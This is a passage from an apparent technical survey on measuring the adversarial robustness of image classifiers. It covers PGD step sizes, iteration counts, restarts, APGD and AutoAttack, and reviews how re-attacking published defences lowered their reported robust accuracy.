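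In an earlier conference paper, Rajhans and Khawarev found that ten-step PGD with α = 0.01 was weaker than single-step FGSM. The index on the traffic data was 0.733 under PGD and 0.692 under FGSM. Reviewers found this odd because PGD is meant to improve on FGSM, so Rajhans and Khawarev reran PGD with five step sizes, keeping T = 10. They used nine evenly spaced nonzero budgets, from 0.033 to ε_max = 0.3. The second and third columns below apply the reach condition to their settings, assuming the attack starts from the original record.

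| Attack | Reach | Budgets whose edge it can touch | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, α = 0.005 | 0.05 | 1 of 9 | 0.776 |
| PGD, α = 0.01 | 0.10 | 3 of 9 | 0.761 |
| PGD, α = 0.02 | 0.20 | 6 of 9 | 0.724 |
| FGSM | ε | 9 of 9 | 0.713 |
| PGD, α = 0.05 | 0.50 | 9 of 9 | 0.679 |
| PGD, α = 0.10 | 1.00 | 9 of 9 | 0.674 |

PGD overtook FGSM at α = 0.05, the first tested step size for which its reach covered every budget. Doubling α again to 0.10 lowered the index by only 0.005. This small change is also consistent with PGD's reach, because the reach of 0.50 at α = 0.05 was already enough to cross the whole range at seven of the nine budgets. Rajhans and Khawarev report that PGD also overtook FGSM at α = 0.05 on a second dataset, of phishing web addresses.

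They argue instead that at a small budget such as ε = 0.033, ten steps of 0.01 overshoot and the projection clips them, so PGD never reaches the edge that FGSM reaches in one step. At ε = 0.3, they say, the ten steps add up to ε and PGD recovers full strength.

The arithmetic does not support this. Ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.10, which is a third of 0.3. Clipping does not keep a feature away from the edge either, since it moves a feature that has gone past the edge back onto it. At ε = 0.033, a feature that keeps moving in one direction reaches the edge in four steps. So α = 0.01 is adequate at the smallest budgets and too small at the larger ones, the opposite of what they propose. If the attack starts from the original record, PGD with α = 0.01 takes identical steps at every budget from 0.10 upwards, so its accuracy curve should be flat over two thirds of the range.

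They also describe the problem as specific to tabular data with rescaled features, but the reach condition applies to any data. An image attack with αT below ε would also fall short. Using one fixed α for budgets that differed by a factor of nine made the problem visible here.

As a remedy, Rajhans and Khawarev recommend setting α = ε/T for each budget, as MI-FGSM does. At ε = 0.3, this triples the step to 0.03, just enough for the attack to reach the edge of the ε-ball. At ε = 0.033, it cuts the step to a third of the default and leaves no room for steps that reverse direction. The rule α = 2.5ε/T would give 0.075 at ε = 0.3, between the two step sizes that worked best. They did not test any rule that scales α with ε.

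### The spread in the 2020 comparison

Reach cannot explain the differences between step sizes in the 2020 comparison of PGD variants, because every run had 100 iterations and even the smallest step, ε/10, had a reach of 10ε. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for five CIFAR-10 defences under PGD without momentum. The budget is 8/255, except for Pang's model, where it is 0.02.

| Defence | Loss | α = ε/10 | α = ε/4 | α = 2ε |
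|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | DLR | 46.49 | 46.30 | 48.13 |
| Shafahi and colleagues (2019) | Cross-entropy | 44.45 | 45.60 | 48.83 |
| Pang and colleagues (2019) | Cross-entropy | 7.27 | 5.96 | 17.23 |
| Mustafa and colleagues (2019) | Cross-entropy | 17.04 | 13.79 | 4.39 |
| Wang and Zhang (2019), first of two | DLR | 61.40 | 53.79 | 38.23 |

On Mądry's model, the spread was under two points with each of the three losses. With cross-entropy and no momentum, it was also under two points on about two thirds of the 43 models, but it was more than five points on eight of them.

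Among the models with large spreads, a larger α lowered robust accuracy on some and raised it on others. Increasing α from ε/10 to 2ε cut robust accuracy by 23 points on Wang and Zhang's defence and by almost 13 on Mustafa's. On Pang's 2019 defence, an ensemble of three networks, increasing α from ε/4 to 2ε nearly tripled robust accuracy. Shafahi's model had its lowest robust accuracy at the smallest step. Across all 43 models, using cross-entropy and no momentum, 2ε gave the strongest attack of the three steps on 12 models and the weakest on nearly all the others, so no fixed α is reliable for every defence.

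The step size can also change which defence looks better. At α = ε/10 with the DLR loss, Wang and Zhang's defence scored 61.40% and a 2019 model by Carmon and colleagues scored 60.98%. At α = 2ε, they scored 38.23% and 62.41% respectively. AutoAttack supports the second ranking, with scores of 29.35% for Wang and Zhang's defence and 59.53% for Carmon's.

The effect of step size also depends on the loss. With cross-entropy, Wang and Zhang's defence scored 61.92%, 60.61% and 54.96% at the same three step sizes, a spread of seven points instead of 23. A tester who varied the step size but used only cross-entropy would have seen little sign of how far the figure could fall.

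### Why a huge step sometimes works

The repeated-FGSM formula shows how PGD with a step size of 2ε could act as an informed random search, as Croce and Hein suspect it does on some defences. Each step moves to a corner of the allowed set, an image in which nearly every pixel has changed by the full budget. Over 100 iterations and five restarts, the attack tries up to 500 corners, and it succeeds if the classifier gets any of them wrong. If each corner independently had a 0.5% chance of being misclassified, trying 500 would succeed on 92% of images.

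The gradients determine whether the attack tries 500 different corners. On a model with a smooth loss, the gradient signs barely change across the allowed set, so each jump lands on nearly the same corner as the last. Once the attack returns to an earlier image, a deterministic model produces the same gradient, and the attack repeats the same loop until the run ends. The large step then has no benefit, and it prevents the attack from settling on a maximum.

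On a model with masked gradients, the loss may be full of small bumps, and the gradient signs may vary greatly from point to point. An attack with small steps climbs the nearest bump and stays there. With a step of 2ε, the changing signs send the attack to a new corner of the ε-ball each time. The gradients still guide this search to the extent that they indicate where the loss is high.

This only works if there is a gradient to follow, and cross-entropy did not provide one on Atzmon's defence. A random search that does better than small steps can still miss most of the errors. On Mustafa's defence, PGD with a step size of 2ε left 4.39% robust accuracy, while AutoAttack left 0.28%.

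### How APGD sets its own step size

Large steps help explore the allowed set, and small steps help close in on a maximum. APGD moves from large steps to smaller ones, starting with a step size of 2ε and with the option to halve it at each of a series of checkpoints.

The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iterations, and each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. For a run of 100 iterations, that puts the checkpoints at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of two conditions holds:

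- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The second condition detects some cycles that the first does not. Suppose the loss goes from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, drops back to 0.5 and starts again. Exactly 75% of the steps, three in every four, raise the loss, so the first condition does not apply. But the best loss stays at 0.8 after the first cycle, so the second condition halves the step size.

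The table shows how small the steps become if APGD halves them at every checkpoint, and how many steps must raise the loss to avoid a halving under the first condition.

| Checkpoint | Step size before it | Improving steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2ε | 17 of 22 |
| 41 | ε | 15 of 19 |
| 57 | ε/2 | 12 of 16 |
| 70 | ε/4 | 10 of 13 |
| 80 | ε/8 | 8 of 10 |
| 87 | ε/16 | 6 of 7 |
| 93 | ε/32 | 5 of 6 |
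| 99 | ε/64 | 5 of 6 |

Whenever APGD halves the step size, it also returns to the image with the highest loss so far. A smaller step searches a smaller neighbourhood, so it makes sense to start from the best image found. Without this rule, a run that found a good image early and then moved away might take its remaining small steps in a worse region.

The schedule scales with the number of iterations. In a run of 1,000, the first checkpoint comes at iteration 220, so the attack explores for longer before it narrows the search. Croce and Hein found that with more iterations, APGD's loss rose more slowly but ended higher. They leave the tester only the number of iterations to set. The schedule needs no extra gradient computations, since each iteration still takes one forward and one backward pass.

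### APGD against the best fixed step

Croce and Hein report that APGD outperformed the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 32 of the 43 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the CW loss and 35 with the DLR loss. Their cross-entropy results show 30 wins and two ties. The median gain among the wins was about 0.3 points, and the largest was 1.9.

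These gains are small partly because APGD is compared with the best of the six versions for each model, chosen after seeing the results. A tester who runs a single fixed step doesn't know in advance which one will work. On the defences most sensitive to step size, APGD avoided the worst outcomes.

| Defence | Loss | Six fixed-step versions | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang (2019), first of two | DLR | 38.23 to 61.40 | 40.33 |
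| Mustafa and colleagues (2019) | Cross-entropy | 4.39 to 17.06 | 4.48 |
| Pang and colleagues (2019) | Cross-entropy | 5.44 to 17.23 | 3.53 |

With cross-entropy, APGD did worse than the best fixed step on 11 models. The difference was below 0.1 points on five of them and between 2.2 and 6.8 points on the other six, where the best fixed version was always plain PGD at 2ε. The largest gap was on Zhang and Xu's defence, where APGD gave 69.36% and PGD at 2ε gave 62.52%.

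APGD also begins at 2ε, so its disadvantage on these models probably comes from reducing its step size too soon. When an attack succeeds by jumping around at random, many of its jumps lower the loss, but APGD keeps the 2ε step only if at least 17 of the first 22 jumps raise the loss. Otherwise it has moved to ε by iteration 23, while PGD uses 2ε for the whole run. APGD's momentum term also shortens the early jumps. On all six models, AutoAttack found a much lower robust accuracy than either method, so an evaluation that relied on cross-entropy alone would have overstated robustness even with a better step size.

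Croce and Hein repeated the comparison on six models trained for ℓ2 robustness. In that norm, the attack steps along the gradient scaled to unit length. APGD gave the lowest robust accuracy, including ties, on four of the six models with cross-entropy, five with the CW loss and four with the DLR loss.

### Hand-set schedules

A tester can also shrink the step size at times chosen in advance. Gowal and colleagues start at 0.1 and divide it by ten halfway through the run and again at three quarters. In a run of 200 iterations, that means 100 steps at 0.1, 50 at 0.01 and 50 at 0.001. They use the Adam optimiser instead of the sign function because they found it more consistent and less sensitive to the step size. The sign function worked better in some cases, such as on models whose activations saturate.

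Adam's first step moves each pixel by about the full step size, whatever the size of its gradient. At ε = 8/255, with pixel values between 0 and 1, a step size of 0.1 is 3.2ε, and the two cuts reduce it to 0.32ε and then 0.032ε. This range is similar to APGD's. On MNIST, where the usual budget is 0.3, the same schedule starts at ε/3. Gowal and colleagues describe their values as a starting point that testers need to tune for each case.

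Unlike APGD, this schedule cuts the step size whether or not the attack is still making progress, and it does not return to the best point. It is easy to add to an existing PGD program. Gowal and colleagues say that a schedule can reduce some of the weakness that masked gradients cause, without many more steps. They also report that the common default, sign steps with a fixed α of about ε/10 and the cross-entropy loss, was suboptimal on every model and dataset they had tested over the previous year.

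The benefit of tuning PGD depends on the model. For Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, the public leaderboard listed 89.62% accuracy under PGD with 100 steps and 50 restarts, and Gowal and colleagues lowered this to 89.03% with the same number of steps and restarts. On the corresponding CIFAR-10 network, with 20 steps and ten restarts, tuning lowered accuracy only from 45.21% to 45.18%. Gowal and colleagues also tuned the optimiser and the loss, so the step-size schedule may account for only part of either reduction.

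## Iteration count and restarts

After setting the step size, a tester must choose the number of iterations per run and the number of runs per image. Running T iterations from each of R starting points takes T × R gradient computations per image, so for a fixed amount of computing time, more iterations mean fewer restarts. High values do not make up for a poor step size or loss, even though they look thorough in a paper.

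### What more iterations can and cannot do

Extra iterations let pixel values reach the edge of the allowed set and reverse direction when the gradient changes. With a fixed step size, a longer run from the same start begins with the same steps as a shorter one, so it finds at least as many adversarial examples, provided the tester checks the image after every step.

But once fixed-size steps carry a pixel back and forth across a maximum, extra iterations do not bring it any closer. In the earlier example with α = ε/4, the pixel came within 0.08ε of its best value after one step and would not get closer in 1,000. More iterations also cannot move the run to a different maximum unless the steps are large enough to jump there.

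Croce and Hein measured this in 2020 by running PGD for 1,000 iterations at seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. They attacked 1,000 test images on each of four networks, the MNIST and CIFAR-10 models from Mądry and colleagues and from TRADES. At each iteration they recorded the highest average cross-entropy loss so far and the share of images on which the attack had not yet succeeded.

Both curves levelled off after a few iterations at most step sizes, and the level depended on the step size. Only the smallest steps kept making progress for longer, as expected when a pixel needs 200 steps of ε/100 to cross its range, but their final results were no better. The pattern was much the same with and without momentum. A label such as "PGD-1000" therefore doesn't show that an attack was strong, because most of the 1,000 iterations may have added nothing.

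APGD makes better use of extra iterations than fixed-step PGD because it shrinks its steps during the run. Croce and Hein ran it separately with 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 iterations. At every iteration count it reached a higher loss than fixed-step PGD, and almost always a lower robust accuracy. They needed separate runs because APGD's step-size schedule depends on the total number of iterations, so the first 100 iterations of a 1,000-iteration run can give a worse result than a complete 100-iteration run.

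### Adversarial logit pairing

A defence from 2018 became the standard example of a result that depended on a short attack. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a penalty to training that pushes the logits of an image and its adversarial version closer together. For an image x, an adversarial version x′ and a distance D between logit vectors, adversarial logit pairing (ALP) minimises the average of

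L(x, y) + λ · D( z(x), z(x′) )

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Kannan and colleagues reported that ALP raised accuracy on ImageNet under white-box PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%. The attack was targeted, with a budget of 16/255.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested a model released by the method's inventors. Raising the number of PGD steps in the inventors' own evaluation code from the default of 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. They then wrote a standard PGD attack and ran it until it converged or reached 1,000 steps. At the same budget of 16/255, with random target classes, the model labelled 0.6% of images correctly and assigned the target class to 98.6%. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

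Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around test images and found that ALP sometimes made it lower and bumpier near the original image. PGD needed more steps than on an ordinary network but still succeeded. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said their published figures came from different models that they had not released. The 27.9% and the 0.6% therefore describe different networks, and the gap between them does not isolate the effect of the longer attack.

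Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, made a cleaner comparison by running weak and strong attack settings on the same networks. They also tested two less compute-intensive methods from the original logit pairing paper: clean logit pairing, which matches the logits of pairs of unaltered images, and logit squeezing, which penalises large logits. They searched over step sizes and iteration counts before adding restarts, and used 1,000 test images per dataset.

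| Dataset | Default PGD, one run | Tuned PGD | Runs in the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | T = 40, α = ε/30 | T = 200, α = 0.65 ε | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255 | T = 10, α = ε/8 | T = 400, α = ε/4 | 100 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ε = 16/255 | T = 10, α = ε/8 | T = 400, α = ε/4 | 100 |

The next table gives robust accuracy in per cent. The attacks on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, were targeted, and the others were untargeted.

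| Dataset | Training | Default PGD | Tuned, one run | Tuned, many runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| MNIST | Adversarial training | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| MNIST | Adversarial training with ALP | 96.6 | 93.8 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit squeezing | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 16.0 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
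| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training with ALP | 19.0 | 8.1 | 6.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Released ALP model | 31.8 | 10.0 | 3.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial training | 25.5 | 19.5 | 16.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial training with ALP | 25.4 | 19.6 | 16.5 |

Tuning changed the step size and the iteration count together, so the first drop in each row does not show the effect of either one alone. The second drop comes from restarts alone. For logit squeezing on MNIST, tuning removed 31.6 points and restarts removed another 34.0.

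The stronger attacks also changed which defence looked best. On Tiny ImageNet, the released ALP model scored 6.3 points above adversarial training under default PGD but 12.7 points below it under the strongest attack. On MNIST, adding ALP to adversarial training appeared to give a gain of 1.1 points after one tuned run but a loss of 2.3 points after 10,000 runs.

ALP did better in some other combinations. When half of the training images were adversarial and half were clean, adding ALP raised accuracy under the strongest attack by 1.7 points on MNIST, 3.2 on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on Tiny ImageNet. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that ALP may add some robustness, though far less than its inventors claimed. They could not rule out that even this smaller gain comes from a distorted loss surface.

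### How restarts work

A restart gives PGD a new random starting point, from which it may climb to a different maximum. Suppose one run breaks a given image with probability p. If the runs are independent, the image survives R runs with probability

(1 − p)^R

At p = 0.1, it survives five runs 59% of the time and 20 runs 12% of the time. The table shows other cases.

| Chance that one run succeeds | Survives 1 run | 5 runs | 20 runs | 100 runs | 10,000 runs |
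|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 3% | Under 0.01% | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 59% | 12% | Under 0.01% | Practically 0 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% | Practically 0 |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | Under 0.01% |

The value of p varies across the images in a test set, and expected robust accuracy after R runs is the average of (1 − p)^R over all of them. It falls quickly while restarts break the easy images, then slowly. Suppose that out of 100 images, 40 are truly robust, 40 have p = 0.9 and 20 have p = 0.01. Expected robust accuracy is 64% after one run, 59% after five and 56% after 20. A tester might conclude from the small change between five and 20 runs that the figure has settled, but it would fall to 47% after 100 runs, and the true value is 40%.

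Mosbach and colleagues ran PGD 10,000 times on single images against their MNIST network with clean logit pairing and plotted the final losses. On some images, only a small share of the starting points led to a cross-entropy loss above −log 0.1 = 2.30. With ten classes, a loss above this threshold guarantees a wrong label, because the correct class has a probability below 0.1 and at least one other class must have more.

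Restarts helped less on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where 100 runs lowered robust accuracy only from 7.6% to 6.7%. They add nothing if every run starts at the original image, because the runs are then identical for a deterministic model. They also cannot help if p is zero for the chosen loss and step size, even when an adversarial example exists.

More queries and restarts can also strengthen attacks that don't use gradients. Square Attack, AutoAttack's random-search attack, reduced the robust accuracy of a 2020 defence by Xiao and colleagues to 20.44% with one run of 5,000 queries. Croce and Hein then used ten restarts and a limit of 10,000 queries, which reduced robust accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

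### Dividing a fixed number of gradients

With G gradient computations per image, a tester can afford G/T runs of length T. If p(T) is the chance that one run of that length succeeds, the image survives with probability

(1 − p(T))^(G/T)

The next table uses G = 1,000 and invented values of p(T) that rise steeply and then level off.

| Iterations per run | Runs | Chance that one run succeeds | Image survives all runs |
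|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.01 | 37% |
| 20 | 50 | 0.05 | 8% |
| 50 | 20 | 0.15 | 4% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.20 | 11% |
| 200 | 5 | 0.22 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.23 | 77% |

The best choice here is 20 runs of 50 iterations. Shorter runs stop before they get anywhere, and longer runs spend most of their time on the plateau. Doubling the length of a run pays off only if

1 − p(2T) < (1 − p(T))²

For example, if a run of 100 iterations succeeds with probability 0.20, two independent runs succeed with probability 0.36, so a single run of 200 iterations is a better use of the same compute only if it succeeds more often than that. When the chance of success is small, doubling the length of a run must nearly double that chance to match a restart. The best split between run length and restarts varies by image and model, so a tester has to estimate it by trying several lengths on a sample of images.

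Published evaluations differ greatly in how many gradient computations they use per image. The strongest MNIST attack by Mosbach and colleagues used 200 iterations and 10,000 restarts, or two million gradient computations for each image on which every restart failed. The 2020 comparison of PGD variants used at most 500 per image.

Qin and colleagues ran one of the most compute-intensive evaluations in Croce and Hein's survey on their own 2019 CIFAR-10 model. They used a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, or 36,000 iterations per surviving image, and reported a robust accuracy of 52.81%. AutoAttack gave 52.84%, a difference of about three images in 10,000. For the other 48 deterministic models in the survey, AutoAttack gave a lower figure than the original paper.

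APGD with the targeted DLR loss achieved almost the same result with a fortieth of the iterations that Qin and colleagues used. Its nine runs, totaling 900 iterations, reduced the robust accuracy of Qin's model to 52.85%.

### The last iterate or any successful one

Each run produces T new images, called iterates, and a tester can check all of them or only the last. Checking only the last misses runs that find an adversarial example but end on an image that isn't adversarial. The resulting robust accuracy can therefore be higher than checking every iterate would give, but never lower.

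Fixed steps make this possible. The table shows invented values of the CW loss for one image over six iterations. The loss is positive exactly when the predicted label is wrong.

| Iteration | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW loss | −0.8 | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.2 |

The attack first succeeds at iteration 3, then steps back and forth across the decision boundary. A tester who checks only the last iterate would count the image as broken at T = 5 and as robust at T = 6. Under this rule, a longer attack can raise the reported robust accuracy.

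Keeping the iterate with the highest loss solves the problem for the CW loss but not for cross-entropy. Suppose a picture of a cat passes through these two iterates:

| Cat | Dog | Ship | Label | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.09 | Dog | 0.80 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Cat | 0.92 |

The second iterate has the higher loss, yet the classifier labels it correctly. A program that kept only the second iterate would discard the adversarial example it had already found. It is safer to check the label at every iterate and store the first success. This adds almost no computation, since PGD already computes the logits at each step to get the gradient, and only the final iterate needs an extra forward pass.

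### Studies since 2025

Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, checked whether restarts would change their comparison of differential and standard attention. Differential attention subtracts one attention map from another to suppress irrelevant detail. The study found that it often makes image models easier to attack. The main results averaged the attack success rate over several runs. Rerunning PGD with three random starts per image raised success rates but did not change how the two designs compared.

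The check covered small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and larger pretrained models on ImageNet and COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. None of these models had robust training. The check also used only three restarts. If one run has a 1% chance of breaking an image, three runs will all fail 97% of the time, so the check could easily miss the kind of reversal that Mosbach and colleagues saw after 100 or 10,000 runs.

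Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect of iteration count in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*. They attacked 42 pretrained image encoders (networks that turn a picture into a list of features), each with a linear classifier on top. They used up to 994 images from 100 ImageNet classes, an ℓ2 budget of ε = 0.25, and five restarts at each of two step sizes, ε/4 and ε/10.

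Raising the iteration count T from 10 to 200 cut the share of initially correct images that survived from 60.1% to 8.4% on one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, but by only 2.0 points on another, DINO ViT-S/16. Seventeen of the 42 encoders lost at least 20 points. Survival at ten iterations was almost no help in predicting which encoders these would be, with a rank correlation of −0.006, where 0 means no relation.

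Huang and colleagues found that a quantity they call drift was a better predictor. To calculate it, they take how much further PGD lowers the gap between the correct class and its nearest rival than a single full-size gradient step does, and divide that by the drop a linear model would predict. Median drift at ten iterations had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the later loss. Running the long attack on only the 11 encoders with the most drift would find 11 of the 17 fragile ones, compared with five for the 11 encoders with the highest survival rate.

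They also ranked 20 of the encoders by median drift with one restart and with five, and the two rankings had a correlation above 0.97. This does not establish that robust accuracy would rank the encoders the same way. On all 42 encoders, drift from a single restart was a weaker predictor of the later loss, with a correlation of 0.72.

Even 200 iterations were too few for some images. On five encoders, Huang and colleagues extended the attack to 500 iterations and looked at images that had survived 200. The longer attack broke 79 of the 283 images where the first step had fallen well short of the linear prediction and drift was high, but none of the 478 where both the shortfall and drift were low. Huang and colleagues scored only the single-step result and the last iterate of each run, so they may overstate survival at every length.

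Raising the iteration count T from 10 to 200 did not lower the robust accuracy of four adversarially robust encoders. But the perturbation budget was small, a twelfth of the ℓ2 budget of 3 that Croce and Hein used for ImageNet, and these encoders scored the correct class well above the others. Ten iterations could still be too few at the larger budgets that papers on defences normally use.

Durgule (2026) recorded how PGD-20 progressed from one random start on 3,000 correctly classified Fashion-MNIST images for each of three small networks. Two of the networks were adversarially trained, one at ε = 0.1 and the other at ε = 0.2. Their average loss curves nearly coincided, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness.

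However, the contrast mixes two perturbation budgets. Durgule recorded the curves at ε = 0.1, where the two networks had robust accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%. With accuracies this close, one would expect similar curves. Durgule also reports that the iteration at which each image first fails separates the networks more clearly than the loss does, but that comparison used ε = 0.1 too. The evidence covers one small architecture and one dataset.

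The general warning about average loss still holds, because the same average can correspond to different robust accuracies. If ten images each end with a loss of 0.4, the correct class has a probability of 0.67 on every image, and robust accuracy is 100%. If nine end at 0.1 and one at 3.1, the average is again 0.4, but the correct class has a probability of only 0.045 on the last image. With ten classes, another class must have a higher probability, so that image is misclassified and robust accuracy is 90%.

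## How reported figures changed when defences were attacked again

In 2020, Croce and Hein measured how far a more thorough attack would lower the published robust accuracy of 49 models from recent defence papers. They attacked every model with AutoAttack, which uses the same settings for all defences.

### AutoAttack's four parts

AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image:

- APGD with cross-entropy, in one run of 100 iterations.
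- APGD with the targeted DLR loss (a rescaled logit gap), in nine runs of 100 iterations. Each run aims at one of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
- FAB, a minimum-distance attack, also in nine runs of 100 iterations. At each step it treats the boundary between the correct class and the target class as flat and looks for the smallest change that crosses it.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It makes random changes, reads the model's scores and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

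An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. This worst-case count helps because the attacks break different images. On one of two models that Wang and Zhang published in 2019, the attacks separately left robust accuracies of 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22%, in the order listed. Together they left 29.35%. Of the 10,000 images, the other attacks broke 184 that the strongest single attack had missed.

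The combination also protects against one attack failing completely. Each attack in it failed badly on at least one model, as the table shows (robust accuracies in per cent).

| Part | Defence | Left by this part | Left by the best part |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | Pang and colleagues (2020), no adversarial training | 89.48 | 0.00 |
| FAB | Xiao and colleagues (2020) | 79.28 | 20.44 |
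| Square Attack | Chan and colleagues (2020) | 71.43 | 0.53 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | Xiao and colleagues (2020) | 32.34 | 20.44 |

FAB's 79.28% is the model's accuracy on unaltered images, so FAB did not break a single one.

### The 2020 re-evaluation

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of the 49 models. The exception was Qin's 2019 model, whose original evaluation had already used 180 restarts. The reduction was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, including eight for which it was more than 30. One MNIST defence's robust accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero. The median reduction was about 3.9 points, so the typical paper had overstated robustness moderately, while a minority described defences that had little or no robustness.

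The targeted DLR part alone gave a lower figure than the paper reported for 45 of the 49 models, but the cross-entropy part did so for only 21. Both parts use APGD with 100 iterations per run, so most of this difference must come from the loss, the targets and the number of runs.

The re-evaluation also changed the ranking. The next table shows the five models with the highest published figures among the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at ε = 8/255, along with Mądry's model for comparison.

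| Defence | Published | Rank | AutoAttack | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7 | 1 | 36.45 | 17 |
| Wang and Zhang, second model | 66.9 | 2 | 26.93 | 22 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5 | 3 | 59.53 | 1 |
| Zhang and Wang (feature scattering) | 60.6 | 4 | 36.64 | 16 |
| Wang and Zhang, first model | 58.6 | 5 | 29.35 | 21 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04 | 17 | 44.04 | 10 |

Mądry's model rose seven places although its figure fell by three points. The models whose figures fell most were unusually accurate on clean images. All seven models with clean accuracy above 89.9% lost at least 15 points, while only two of the other 18 lost more than six. This pattern held in 2020, but some models now combine 93% clean accuracy with robust accuracy above 70%.

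AutoAttack's figures are still upper bounds, but in a few cases a proof shows how tight they are. One MNIST network in the survey has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack gave 93.96%, so the true value is at most 0.64 points lower. The published figure from attacks was 96.38%. The network's inventors trained it to be easy to verify, and it may also be easier than most to attack effectively.

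### Feature scattering, setting by setting

Feature scattering, which Zhang and Wang published in 2019, is a form of adversarial training that perturbs the training images by pushing their internal features apart, without using the labels. The table uses Croce and Hein's results to compare this defence with Mądry's model under the same attacks, giving robust accuracy in per cent at ε = 8/255. The PGD runs used 100 iterations and five restarts.

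| Attack | Feature scattering | Mądry's model |
|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 60.6 | 47.04 |
| PGD, cross-entropy, α = ε/10 | 67.38 | 44.93 |
| PGD, cross-entropy, α = 2ε | 57.31 | 46.46 |
| The same with momentum | 61.15 | 44.99 |
| PGD, CW loss, α = ε/10 | 55.98 | 45.98 |
| PGD, CW loss, α = 2ε | 48.59 | 47.47 |
| PGD, DLR loss, α = 2ε | 46.57 | 48.13 |
| APGD, untargeted DLR loss | 48.96 | 46.03 |
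| APGD, targeted DLR loss | 37.29 | 44.28 |
| AutoAttack | 36.64 | 44.04 |

The results for feature scattering vary by more than 30 percentage points, compared with about four for Mądry's model. A tester who ran PGD with cross-entropy loss and small steps would have reported 67.38% for feature scattering, which is higher than the published figure and nearly twice the AutoAttack figure.

Raising the step size α from ε/10 to 2ε lowered the cross-entropy result by 10.07 points, and then switching to the CW loss lowered it by another 8.72. In the opposite order, switching the loss lowered the result by 11.40 points and raising the step size lowered it by another 7.39. The total is the same, but the effect of each change depends on which one the tester makes first, so a figure for the effect of step size is incomplete unless it names the loss.

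Targeting made the largest single difference. With APGD and the DLR loss, targeting each wrong class in turn lowered robust accuracy from 48.96% to 37.29%, although the targeted version also used nine runs instead of five. Restarts had a smaller effect, with robust accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy falling from 64.42% after one run to 62.03% after five. The other three attacks in AutoAttack lowered the targeted result by only 0.65 points, or 65 images.

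Feature scattering is 13.56 points ahead of Mądry's model in the published figures but 7.40 points behind it under AutoAttack. Careful tuning of ordinary PGD would not have revealed this reversal. With the lowest of Croce and Hein's 18 fixed-step results for each model, feature scattering still leads, with 46.57% against 44.81%. Mądry's model is clearly ahead under both FAB and targeted APGD.

### What the comparison cannot isolate

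The drop from a published figure to AutoAttack's figure has several causes. The original evaluations used their own code, numbers of restarts and step sizes. Croce and Hein also note that some papers used only part of the test set. With 1,000 random images and a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error from sampling is about 1.6 points. A three-point drop, like that of Mądry's model, could therefore be partly due to the choice of images.

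The published figure is sometimes unclear. Mądry's 2017 paper reports 45.8% accuracy under PGD-20 for a network with 87.3% clean accuracy, while Croce and Hein list a reported figure of 47.04% for a network with 87.14% clean accuracy.

Retraining a model may also change its reported robustness. Croce and Hein could not obtain the original weights of every model, and they retrained three of the ℓ∞ models from released code. Details of training may shift robust accuracy by about five points. Under AutoAttack, Mądry's CIFAR-10 model has a robust accuracy of 44.04% and Engstrom's has 49.25%, although both come from ordinary adversarial training. The two networks also differ in architecture, which may explain part of the gap.

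Croce and Hein tested the released weights of both feature scattering and Mądry's model, so the reversal shows that one released network is less robust than the other. It is weaker evidence that feature scattering is a worse training method than Mądry's, because details unrelated to either method can account for much of a 7.40-point gap between single networks. Comparisons within the table do not have this problem, because the same people ran different attacks on the same weights.

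### Where a fixed ensemble fails

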